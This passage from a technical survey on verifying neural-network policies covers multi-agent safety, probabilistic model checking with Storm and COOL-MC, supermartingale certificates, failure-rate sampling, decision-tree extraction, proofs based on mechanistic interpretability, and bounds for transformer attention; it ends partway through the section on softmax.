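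Exactness requires one on-off variable for each unstable neuron at each step. With ten unstable neurons per step, the 50 decisions of the cruise-control task would need 500 variables. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit the number of variables. Their method keeps the neurons with the largest triangle relaxations exact and relaxes the others, so the result is still sound but less precise. They illustrate the trade-off on a network with ten hidden neurons, five steps into a run. The method also models the environment as a recurrent network, so its "exact" sets do not account for differences between that network and the real environment.

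### Several agents

Agents that act together can fail even if each follows its own safety rule. Suppose two robots approach a doorway from opposite sides, and each has a proof that it never enters an occupied doorway. If they arrive at the same moment, both find it empty, enter and collide.

Marzari and colleagues define a cooperative team as violating a property when at least one agent's own policy breaks it. This lets a verifier check the agents separately and in parallel, but it would miss this collision unless each robot's property also accounted for the other robot. The researchers leave open when separate checks are enough to guarantee the team's safety.

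Checking each robot separately is enough if each one provably stays in its own zone whatever the others do, and the zones don't overlap. When robots share space, a verifier can treat the others as disturbances, assuming only that they stay within their speed limits. This is sound, but in a narrow corridor it may rule out every useful policy, because it has to allow for the other robots deliberately ramming the one being checked.

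The remaining option is to verify all the policies together in one closed loop. Ten robots with four state variables each would have 40 in total, more than three times as many as any benchmark in the ARCH competition.

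## Agents and environments that involve chance

When chance affects what happens, it is often impossible to prove that an agent never fails. For example, an agent walking on a slippery floor will sometimes fall even if it follows the best policy. A verifier then has to calculate the probability of failure.

### Worst-case and average risk

Suppose a drone flies for ten steps. In each step it has a 1% risk of crashing under wind condition A and a 5% risk under condition B. It completes the flight only if it survives every step, so the total risk under A is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. For other winds the answer depends on what the model assumes:

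| Assumption about the wind | Risk of a crash within ten steps |
|---|---|
| A throughout | 9.6% |
| B throughout | 40.1% |
| An even draw between A and B before every step | 26.3% |
| One even draw that holds for the whole flight | 24.8% |
| Either condition may hold at any step, with no stated odds | anywhere from 9.6% to 40.1% |

In the last row the wind is an unresolved choice. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates probabilities for models with both chance and unresolved choice, works backwards from the end of the flight. Write r_k for the highest possible risk with k steps left. Then r₀ = 0 and

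$$r_k = \max\bigl(0.01 + 0.99\,r_{k-1},\;\; 0.05 + 0.95\,r_{k-1}\bigr).$$

This gives 5% for one step, 9.75% for two and 40.1% for ten. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the best case, 9.6%. For a safety claim, the checker reports the worst case.

The worst case is the right figure if nobody knows the odds of each wind, but it exaggerates the risk if B is rare. The choice of figure can also change which policy looks safer. Suppose another policy has a risk of 2.5% per step under A and 4% under B. Its worst case over ten steps is 33.5%, lower than the first policy's 40.1%. With an even draw before every step, however, its risk is 28.1%, higher than the first policy's 26.3%.

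Small errors in the assumed probabilities can change results a great deal. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) show this with a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. With a fair die and the best strategy, the players win 63.1% of games. If the probability of each face can differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the best strategy wins between 43.2% of games, with the least favourable die, and 79.6%, with the most favourable.

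### Model checking a trained policy

Once a trained policy settles the choice of action, the model of the environment becomes a Markov chain, in which every state has fixed odds for the next one. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe a tool that builds this chain and passes it to the model checker Storm. It proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the starting state to get its action.
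2. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. Repeat this for each new state until no more appear.
4. Solve for the probability of the property.

Properties for this kind of checking are usually in PCTL, a logic for statements about probability and time. For example,

$$P_{\ge 0.99}(\lnot\,\text{crash}\ \ U\ \ \text{landed})$$

requires that, with a probability of at least 99%, the drone does not crash until it has landed. To check this, the model checker assigns an unknown x_s to each state s, the probability of success from there. It is 1 in landed states and 0 in states from which the drone can no longer land safely. In every other state it is the average over the next states, weighted by their odds. Suppose a hovering drone lands with probability 20% in each step, crashes with probability 3% and otherwise keeps hovering. Then

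$$x = 0.20 + 0.77x, \qquad x = \frac{0.20}{0.23} \approx 0.87,$$

so the property is false. A real policy may give a million such equations, which Storm solves approximately. By default it aims for a precision of 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosened this to 0.1, the computed chance of winning the orchard game fell from 0.631 to 0.582.

The network's size hardly matters to COOL-MC, because the tool only runs the network on single states and never has to bound the network's outputs. But COOL-MC needs a finite list of states and actions, and a policy without memory. For continuous states, a verifier can group similar states into cells and give each transition a range of probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) cites MOSAIC, a tool that builds such models of neural controllers.

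Using a Markov chain with fixed odds also assumes that the agent has exact sensors. Gross and colleagues modeled a taxi without an accurate fuel gauge by allowing any action that the policy would take at some fuel level within a range. This leaves the choice of action open again, so Storm returns a best and a worst case.

### What the calculation can reveal

A policy that usually acts well can still be certain to break a requirement. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models wrote the weights of small networks that drive a simulated taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met the requirement with probability 1. After the language model corrected many of the network's mistakes,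 the network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states, but its probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0.

Both results are possible because the share of good actions counts every state equally, including those the taxi never visits. The original network's mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result, while at least one of the repaired network's few mistakes was on the taxi's route. Another round of editing, this time with feedback from Storm, restored the probability to 1.

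The chain also has to match the way the agent picks its actions. Many reinforcement-learning policies assign a probability to each action and draw one at random. The odds of moving from state s to state s′ are then

$$P(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a),$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a. If a policy moves up 30% of the time and this leads to a certain square 20% of the time, it adds 6% to the odds of reaching that square.

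Considering only the policy's most likely action in each state produces a smaller Markov chain, but it can give a completely different answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a game in which a climber must dodge falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 if the climber always took the most likely action and 1 if it drew actions at random from the policy's probabilities. The property had no time limit, which probably explains the difference, since even a small risk that keeps recurring eventually leads to a collision. In another game, with a limit of 100 steps, both approaches gave a probability of 0.84.

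### How many states fit in memory

The number of states usually limits what can be verified. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the example of N independent processes with three states each, which have 3ᴺ states together, or about 3.5 billion for N = 20.

Gross and colleagues tested the limit on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. An agent moved around a square grid and had to avoid two moving obstacles, and they queried the expected number of steps before a collision.

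| Grid | States in the full model | States under the policy | Time to build the chain | Time to solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | out of memory |

The policy's chain for the smallest grid has 100³ states, because each of the three objects can be on any of 100 cells. A 20 × 20 grid would have 64 million. Fixing the policy barely reduces the number of states, since the obstacles can move anywhere on the grid whatever the agent does. But it cuts the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which was enough for the smallest grid to fit in memory when the full model had not.

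Fixing the policy shrinks the model far more when the policy keeps the system within a small range of states. *COOL-MC* (2026) uses the tool to check a blood bank's policy for ordering platelets. The policy can reach only 5,209 of the full model's 1,684,220 states, and its risk of running out of stock within 200 steps, or 100 days, is 2.9%. The full model was still small enough for Storm to calculate the best possible policy, whose risk is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a case like this, the blood bank could use the best policy instead of training one. Checking a trained network is most useful when the full model is too large to solve but the chain produced by following the network is not.

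The 2.9% figure also misses some shortages, because the model's "empty" state is narrower than the usual meaning of a stockout. The model adds each order to the stock in the same step in which it subtracts the day's demand. Suppose hospitals ask for 20 units when the bank has 12 in stock and 5 on order. The bank can't supply 8 of the units, but the next state contains 5 fresh ones, so it doesn't count as empty.

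Another paper titled *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Under the trained policy, the probability that a bridge fails is 3.55%, although some policy in the full model avoids failure entirely. The trained policy's chain has 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full model.

Running the network on every state can take too long even when there is enough memory. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) reports an attempt to check two policies that play a simplified Pokémon battle against each other. The check of the full battle had not finished after 24 hours. Checking an endgame with 6,720 states took under seven minutes.

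### Supermartingale certificates

A certificate can bound a probability without listing the states, much as a barrier certificate can prove safety without following the agent step by step. It uses a function V that is never negative and whose average value doesn't rise from one step to the next:

$$V(x) \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x\bigr] \le V(x).$$

The values of such a function along a run form what mathematicians call a supermartingale. Suppose V is at least β in every unsafe state, and the agent starts at x₀. Imagine stopping each run as soon as it becomes unsafe. If a share p of runs does so, those runs alone contribute at least pβ to the average of V. This average can't exceed its starting value, V(x₀), so

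$$p \le \frac{V(x_0)}{\beta}.$$

For example, a robot starts two metres from its charger on a path that ends at a cliff, ten metres from the charger. At each step it moves one metre towards the charger with probability 2/3 and one metre towards the cliff with probability 1/3. It stops when it reaches the charger. With x as the distance from the charger, all these functions qualify:

| V(x) | Value at the start | Value at the cliff | Bound on the risk of falling |
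|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 2ˣ | 4 | 1,024 | 0.39% |
| 2ˣ − 1 | 3 | 1,023 | 0.29% |

All three bounds are valid, and the last equals the true risk, but the linear one is far too pessimistic. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore uses neural networks as certificates, because they can follow the true probability more closely than linear functions and become more flexible as neurons are added. As with the deterministic certificates, a verifier then has to prove that the network meets the conditions everywhere in the region.

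A bound on the risk of ever failing is useful only if the agent eventually stops or the risk fades. If the robot always left its charger again, it would be certain to fall off the cliff eventually. The drone in wind A would also eventually crash. Such systems need a bound on the risk of failing within a fixed number of steps, T. If the average of V can rise by at most c per step, that risk is at most (V(x₀) + cT)/β.

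Many papers certify that an agent reaches a goal before it reaches an unsafe state. V must then also fall on average by some minimum amount until the agent reaches the goal. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a continuous-time theorem that guarantees success with probability at least 1 − 1/β, where V is at most 1 at the start and reaches β in the unsafe states. Certifying a 99.9999% probability of success therefore requires a β of one million.

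Such a steep function is hard to verify because a verifier usually checks the condition at the points of a grid and relies on a limit on the function's slope to cover the gaps. A steeper function therefore needs a finer grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) have the network learn the logarithm of V instead, so a value of a million becomes about 14. With this change and tighter limits on the slope, they consistently verified policies for probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

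The other difficulty is that deep policies often don't reach their goals safely with high probability, as *Training with Hard Constraints* notes. No certificate can exist for such a policy, so developers retrain it and try again without knowing what to change.

### Estimating the risk from runs

A developer who lacks a model that a checker can solve can still run the agent many times and count failures. If a policy fails in 0.1% of runs, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent runs without a failure. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 such runs can claim with 95% confidence, as with the samples in randomised smoothing, that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, n independent runs without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n at the same confidence.

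To claim a failure rate of at most one in a billion, a developer needs about three billion runs without a failure. At one second each, these would take 95 years on one computer or about five weeks on a thousand. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate by more than half, to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs.

The calculation assumes that the developer chose the policy before looking at the runs. Suppose a team tests 20 policies, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, on 3,000 runs each. Each policy has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one shows none is about 64%. If the team then deploys a policy because it showed no failures, it needs new runs to support its claim about that policy's failure rate.

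The runs must also come from a specific distribution of conditions. If each condition were equally likely to be drawn before every step, the drone simulations would give an estimate near 26.3%, and running more of them would not reveal the worst case of 40.1%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs enormously by making failures more common in the simulator and then correcting for it. Suppose the drone crashes only if gusts hit it in all three steps of a landing, and each step has a gust with probability 0.001. The true risk is 0.001³, or one in a billion. If the simulator raises the probability of a gust to 0.5, about one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash then counts not as 1 but as its real probability divided by its simulated one:

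$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.5}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-9}.$$

The average estimate over all runs is ⅛ × 8 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹, which is the true risk. With a thousand runs, the standard error is about 8%. Ordinary simulation would need billions of runs to be as accurate.

This works only if the developer knows what causes failures. Suppose a sensor also freezes in one landing in ten million, causing a crash, and the simulator leaves that probability unchanged. The freeze will almost certainly not occur in a thousand runs, so the estimate will still be about one in a billion, although the true risk is about a hundred times higher. The correction also requires knowing the real probability of a gust. If that probability is actually 0.002, the risk from gusts is eight times the estimate.

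### When conditions change

A bound from sampled runs applies only while the agent meets the same mix of conditions as in those runs. Suppose a drone's policy always crashes in fog, and one test run in a thousand takes place in fog. The chance of 3,000 clean runs is then 5%, so a clean record doesn't rule out this flaw at 95% confidence. If the operator later moves the drone to a coast where a fifth of all flights are in fog, it will crash on a fifth of its flights, even though the bound remains correct for the old conditions.

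Model checking and certificates have the same weakness, since they also rely on the probabilities they are given. Using a range of probabilities, as in the orchard game, protects against changes that stay within that range. Marzari and colleagues list changing environments and rare events over long runs among the field's open problems. Manganaris and colleagues accept that probabilistic guarantees for robots may hold only for short periods, but consider them the most feasible approach to long tasks in realistic, uncertain environments.

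### Mapping all unsafe inputs

Another question is how much of a policy's input set is unsafe, and where. In the notation for properties, with X as the input set and Y as the acceptable outputs, the aim is to find the whole set

$$\Gamma = \{\,x \in X : f(x) \notin Y\,\}$$

instead of a single counterexample. A developer can use such a map to collect training data where the policy fails, or to keep the agent away from those states.

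Marzari and colleagues point out that computing the exact size of Γ is #P-hard. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a logical formula instead of only whether any does. Counting is at least as hard, because the count also shows whether there is a solution. Exact methods use case splitting and continue until they have settled every case.

Approximate methods stop earlier. PREMAP uses linear bounds to enclose the unsafe region from outside and inside. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use sampling, so a small part of what they report can be wrong. Marzari and colleagues compare them on several small policies, including the aircraft policy VCAS and a task called Dubins rejoin:

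| Policy | Method | Unsafe region covered | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

For VCAS, ε-ProVe was almost 10,000 times as fast as the exact method. But most of the gain doesn't require sampling, since PREMAP was already about 500 times as fast with no error. On Dubins rejoin, the sampling methods covered more of the unsafe region in less time. A developer can use the approximate maps to find typical failures, but they all leave out part of the unsafe region, so an input outside a map isn't necessarily safe.

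To turn the map into a probability of failure, the developer also has to know how often the closed loop visits each part of the input set, not just how large the unsafe region is. That frequency depends on the policy and on the probabilities in the environment. Suppose 1% of a robot's input set is unsafe by volume, but the region lies just in front of a door that the robot uses in a fifth of its runs. The robot may then fail in up to a fifth of its runs.

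## Using knowledge of a network's internals in a proof

A verifier reads every weight of a network, but its proof doesn't explain what the network does. People call networks opaque because they can't tell what the weights are for, but an algorithm can bound or split a neuron without that knowledge. But if a company keeps its weights secret, an outside verifier can't start, however well the company's engineers understand the model.

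Understanding a network's internals can still shorten a proof. Bollig's network returns the larger of two inputs, and knowing the purpose of each neuron was enough to prove this for all real numbers. It is much less clear whether the same approach works for trained networks.

### Replacing the policy with a decision tree

A developer can avoid analysing the network's internals by building a simpler policy that imitates it and verifying that policy instead. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the ball is left of a certain point, and ends in an action. Each path through the tree covers a box of states, so a verifier has one case per path. The paper's tree for the video game Pong has 769 nodes, 385 of which are end points. A single decision therefore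 involves at most 385 cases, whereas a network with 385 unstable neurons could have 2³⁸⁵.

Their algorithm, VIPER, builds the tree as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Train a tree on these records, giving more weight to states where the wrong action would cost a lot of reward.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches.
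4. Add these records to the old ones, train a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The third step matters because the tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network rarely visits. The weighting keeps the tree small because the tree doesn't need to copy the network's choices in states where any action would do. An earlier method without the weighting needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play Pong perfectly.

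Bastani and colleagues computed the tree's exact robustness at five states in under three seconds each. On a neural policy trained for the comparison, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds at four of these states and timed out after an hour at the fifth. Verifiers have become much faster since, so the gap may be smaller today.

They also proved a property over many steps, for a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. A 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Adding one question to the tree fixed the fault, as did making the paddle slightly longer. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

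This proof covers only the tree, not the network it imitates. The original network did not fail on that counterexample, although Bastani and colleagues point out that it may fail on others. Extending the proof to the network would require showing that the network and the tree choose equally safe actions in every relevant state, which means verifying the network itself. The developer therefore has to deploy the tree for the proof to apply.

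The trees matched their networks' scores in Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. That tree had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues report no proof for it. The Pong tree takes positions and speeds as input instead of the screen image, so its robustness result doesn't cover errors in the software that extracts them.

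A tree that a verifier can check easily may still be hard for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through the rules of VIPER's deep trees, even though a computer can always list them. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so smaller trees may sometimes perform as well.

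### Explanations with a guarantee

A verifier can also show which inputs a decision depends on. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a set S of input features a sufficient explanation if fixing those features guarantees the same decision whatever the others do. For an input x̂ and an input set X, this means

$$\text{for every } x \in X \text{ with } x_i = \hat{x}_i \text{ for all } i \in S,\quad \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(\hat{x}).$$

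Suppose the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) raises an alarm whenever y is at least 1, with both inputs between −1 and 1. At (0.8, 0.1), y is 1.6. If x₁ stays at 0.8, y can't fall below 1.6 for any x₂, so x₁ alone explains the alarm. At (0.3, −0.9), y is 1.2. Changing only x₂ to 0 lowers y to 0.6, and changing only x₁ to −1 lowers it to 0, so neither input alone explains this alarm.

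The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so researchers look for a minimal set, one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. The usual method starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether the decision could change. If it could, or if the verifier runs out of time, the method fixes that feature again. After a timeout, the explanation is still valid but may be larger than necessary.

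A minimal set isn't always the smallest one. Suppose an alarm sounds when A is true or when B and C are both true, and all three are currently true. Freeing A first leads to the explanation {B, C}, while freeing B first leads to the smaller explanation {A}.

These explanations take far more computation than a robustness proof. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so an explanation that treats each value as a feature takes 3,072 queries instead of one. At up to 100 seconds per query, one explanation could take 85 hours. Later queries also tend to be harder because more free features make more neurons unstable.

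*FAME* (2026) therefore produces "abstract" explanations, which can include unnecessary features, and uses attacks to bound how far an explanation could be from a minimal one. The paper reports the first such explanation for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Exact methods are intractable in this setting, though the dataset contains only tiny images.

Each explanation is a proof about every input that shares the fixed features. But the method uses verification to gain understanding, so it doesn't make the network easier to verify.

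### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm that a network's weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation can shorten a proof. Jason Gross is not the Gross who worked on COOL-MC.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer started from different random weights. The property to prove was a lower limit on accuracy over all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. The researchers could state this property for every input because the task has an exact definition.

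The networks have a single layer, which gives each number in the sequence a weight, called attention, and combines the numbers' contributions in proportion to these weights. Gross and colleagues found that all the networks worked in much the same way. A number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 lower, and each number mainly raises its own score as the answer. In the sequence 50, 49, 10, 3, 50 receives about 77% of the attention and 49 nearly all the rest, so 50 scores well above 49. In 50, 49, 49, 49, the three copies of 49 together receive about 47%, so 50 scores only slightly higher. Small effects that this description leaves out could then change the answer.

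The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence, without using any of this knowledge. A second proof uses the fact that the output mixes separate contributions. To show that the network is right on 50, 20, 31, 7, we only need to check simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, such as 50, 20, 20, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. If neither 20 nor 31 can change the answer on its own, a mixture of them can't either. This leaves at most about one million cases (64³ × 4), and the proof computes the quantities they share only once. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

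Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. Since numbers well below the largest get little attention, a proof can treat them as one group and assume the worst case for that group. It can also replace the network's table of attention scores with its dominant pattern and bound the remainder.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
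| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Small numbers grouped, simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with cheaper limits on the attention error | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The averaging trick avoids an error similar to one in interval arithmetic. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 to a score when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, and another part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. The trick moves the predictable part of one contribution into the other before taking the minimum. This doubled the accuracy the proof could guarantee.

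The cubic proof also works for longer sequences. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

But that proof uses only a little of the explanation. It relies mostly on how the parts of a one-layer transformer fit together, which is clear from the design. The proofs that use the rest of the explanation guarantee much less. The simplified attention also didn't reduce the number of operations at this size, and would do so only in larger networks.

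### Why small errors add up

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Its dominant pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with that pattern causes little error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix separately to avoid multiplying them out. Their upper bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

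A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Each multiplication in these networks adds up 32 products. If 32 errors of equal size have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times a single error. A proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a sum of 32 times a single error. It overestimates the error by a factor of 5.7 per multiplication, or about 180 after three multiplications and 34 million after ten.

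The real errors stay small, but a proof must show why. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation that a person could understand.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) later described compact proofs as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, because a wrong explanation gives a weak bound and a complicated one gives a long proof.

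*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn operations similar to adding hours on a clock. Earlier explanations of these networks left out much of their internal structure. The paper gives a fuller explanation and uses it to prove accuracy bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks without a bound did not fit the explanation, so the failed proofs revealed gaps in it.

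People wrote the proofs for all these networks by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to extending this work to larger models. The paper proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder, an additional network that describes the activity of several layers using a shared list of features. When the crosscoders were trained with an extra penalty, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron and data point preserved a significant share of the model's performance. This is an experimental measurement, not yet a proved bound for a large model.

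### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behavior. They usually test one by replacing the activity of everything outside it with constants and checking on sample inputs whether the output stays about the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove this for whole sets of inputs:

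$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad \|f_C(x) - f(x)\| \le \delta,$$

where f_C is the circuit with the rest of the network held constant. The verifier analyses the network and a copy of the circuit side by side, both with the same input. A second guarantee covers the choice of constants. It requires the circuit to match the network on given inputs when the activity outside it takes any value that inputs from a stated set can produce. In experiments on image classifiers, even extremely small changes to the input broke circuits found by sampling.

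Smaller circuits are more useful, but finding a minimal circuit is harder than finding a minimal explanation. This is because removing more parts can repair a broken circuit, whereas freeing more features can never make an insufficient explanation sufficient. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that answers yes if an odd number of its yes-or-no signals are on. One part supplies the correct answer, and two others supply identical signals that cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing the two that cancel leaves a correct circuit with one part.

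For a network with 1,000 components, trying to remove one component at a time until no single removal works can take on the order of a million queries. A binary search takes about ten queries, but guarantees only that at least one of the remaining components is necessary.

In principle, a certified circuit could make later proofs easier. If its outputs never differ from the network's by more than δ, any property that the circuit satisfies with a margin of δ also holds for the network on the same inputs. But establishing δ requires a query about the whole network and the circuit together, so this approach saves work only if someone then checks several properties on the same input set.

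### Verifying the explanation of a language model

Researchers usually explain a language model by using a simpler stand-in for it. A sparse autoencoder, for example, takes the numbers that one layer passes to the next, describes them using a few active features from a long list, and rebuilds the numbers from those features. The features have readable labels, but the model doesn't use the autoencoder.

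In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) first tested whether such descriptions survive a change of wording. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the main features of a request about culturing a pathogen to features about workplace culture. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one-word synonym changes preserved roughly 11 of the autoencoder's 20 strongest features, averaged over the layers, while full paraphrases preserved four or five. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, since 21% of the one-word changes also altered GPT-2's next-word prediction.

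They then verified how closely the stand-in matches the model. For a layer whose values h lie in a set H, the autoencoder A must satisfy

$$\text{for every } h \in H,\quad \|h - A(h)\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

Ladner and Althoff proved this for GPT-2's first layer with a δ below 1, which is about the size of the changes that altered inputs cause in the model's own values. In later layers, the gap grew so large that they doubted the features could still be interpreted meaningfully. Attacks also found larger differences in those layers, so loose bounds don't explain the growth.

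Retraining the sixth layer's autoencoder with a verifier's bounds in the loss reduced the proven gap by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee only two or three of the 20 strongest features when the inputs were altered.

These guarantees cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each set H around sampled values instead of deriving it from the earlier layers, so H may not contain everything the model can produce. To connect the proofs, each layer's outputs would have to fall inside the next layer's set. The sets are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

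### Do large networks have short descriptions?

The case for using interpretability to scale verification assumes that training produces structured networks. All 151 of Gross and colleagues' networks had different weights but used the same algorithm, so one explanation covered them all. If large networks also contain reusable algorithms, a proof could follow those algorithms, and its length would not have to grow exponentially with input length.

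The objection is that returning the largest number has an unusually short description. A large network may have learned millions of unrelated facts and exceptions, and any accurate description of it would have to include them.

A long description need not rule out a proof, though. A proof with a billion steps would be unreadable, but a computer could check it, and a billion steps is far fewer than 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The leftover errors are a more serious problem, because small errors in each layer can make the bound on the output useless. The results so far are consistent with this concern. Proofs lost accuracy as they relied on more approximations, even in one-layer networks, and GPT-2's stand-ins became less faithful in later layers.

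As one possible solution, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of how errors typically combine. Such estimates could be useful, but they would not rule out an input on which the errors are all in the same direction.

Developers could also train networks to have simpler internals, as certified training does for robustness. Ladner and Althoff suggest designing language models and their stand-ins with verification in mind, and retraining parts of a model where the bounds are too loose. Certified training made image classifiers less accurate, and Ladner and Althoff leave open whether language models would also become less capable.

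## Language models and the agents built on them

Language models are transformers, and bounds on transformers are looser and take more computation than bounds on ReLU networks of similar size. Liu, Zhang and Zhao consider transformer verification to be at a very early stage (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026).

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

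A ReLU network multiplies each uncertain value by a fixed weight, which linear bounds handle exactly. A transformer also multiplies uncertain values by each other. It computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. Attention combines them as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. To score how relevant one token is to another, the network multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, number by number, adds the d products and divides by √d. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the network uses these shares to average the values. A change to the input can alter the queries, keys and values all at once.

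Suppose a query number q and a key number k both lie between −1 and 1. Then (1 + q)(1 − k) and (1 − q)(1 + k) can't be negative, and multiplying them out gives two upper bounds on the product:

$$qk \le 1 + q - k, \qquad qk \le 1 - q + k.$$

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first bound gives 3 and the second is exact. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first is exact and the second gives 3. An earlier method always uses the first bound. Taking the smaller of the two at every point would be tighter, but the result is no longer linear, and a verifier that kept both bounds for every product would have to handle exponentially many combinations.

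Liu and colleagues write the smaller bound using a ReLU:

$$\min(1 + q - k,\; 1 - q + k) = 1 + q - k - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(2(q - k)\bigr).$$

Replacing this ReLU by a lower line of slope α then gives

$$qk \le 1 + (1 - 2\alpha)(q - k), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

A slope of 0 gives the first bound and a slope of 1 the second. The BuFFeT tool either picks a slope by a simple rule or tunes it, as α-CROWN does for ordinary neurons. It gave tighter results than the earlier method on most of 1,400 robustness queries about ten sentiment classifiers. The classifiers, which include a compact text model called TinyBERT, label sentences but do not generate text.

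Every choice of slope leaves some slack. At q = k = 0, for example, the bound always allows 1, although the product is 0. If q and k can each move by r from their central values, the slack at the centre is r². GPT-2 adds 64 such products and divides by 8, so the limit on a score can be 8r² too high, which is 0.08 for r = 0.1 and 8 for r = 1. Softmax then takes the exponential of each score, so these errors become factors of about 1.08 and 3,000. This is one reason why guarantees for transformers cover only small changes to the input.

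### Softmax and long inputs

Softmax gives token i the share

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}},$$

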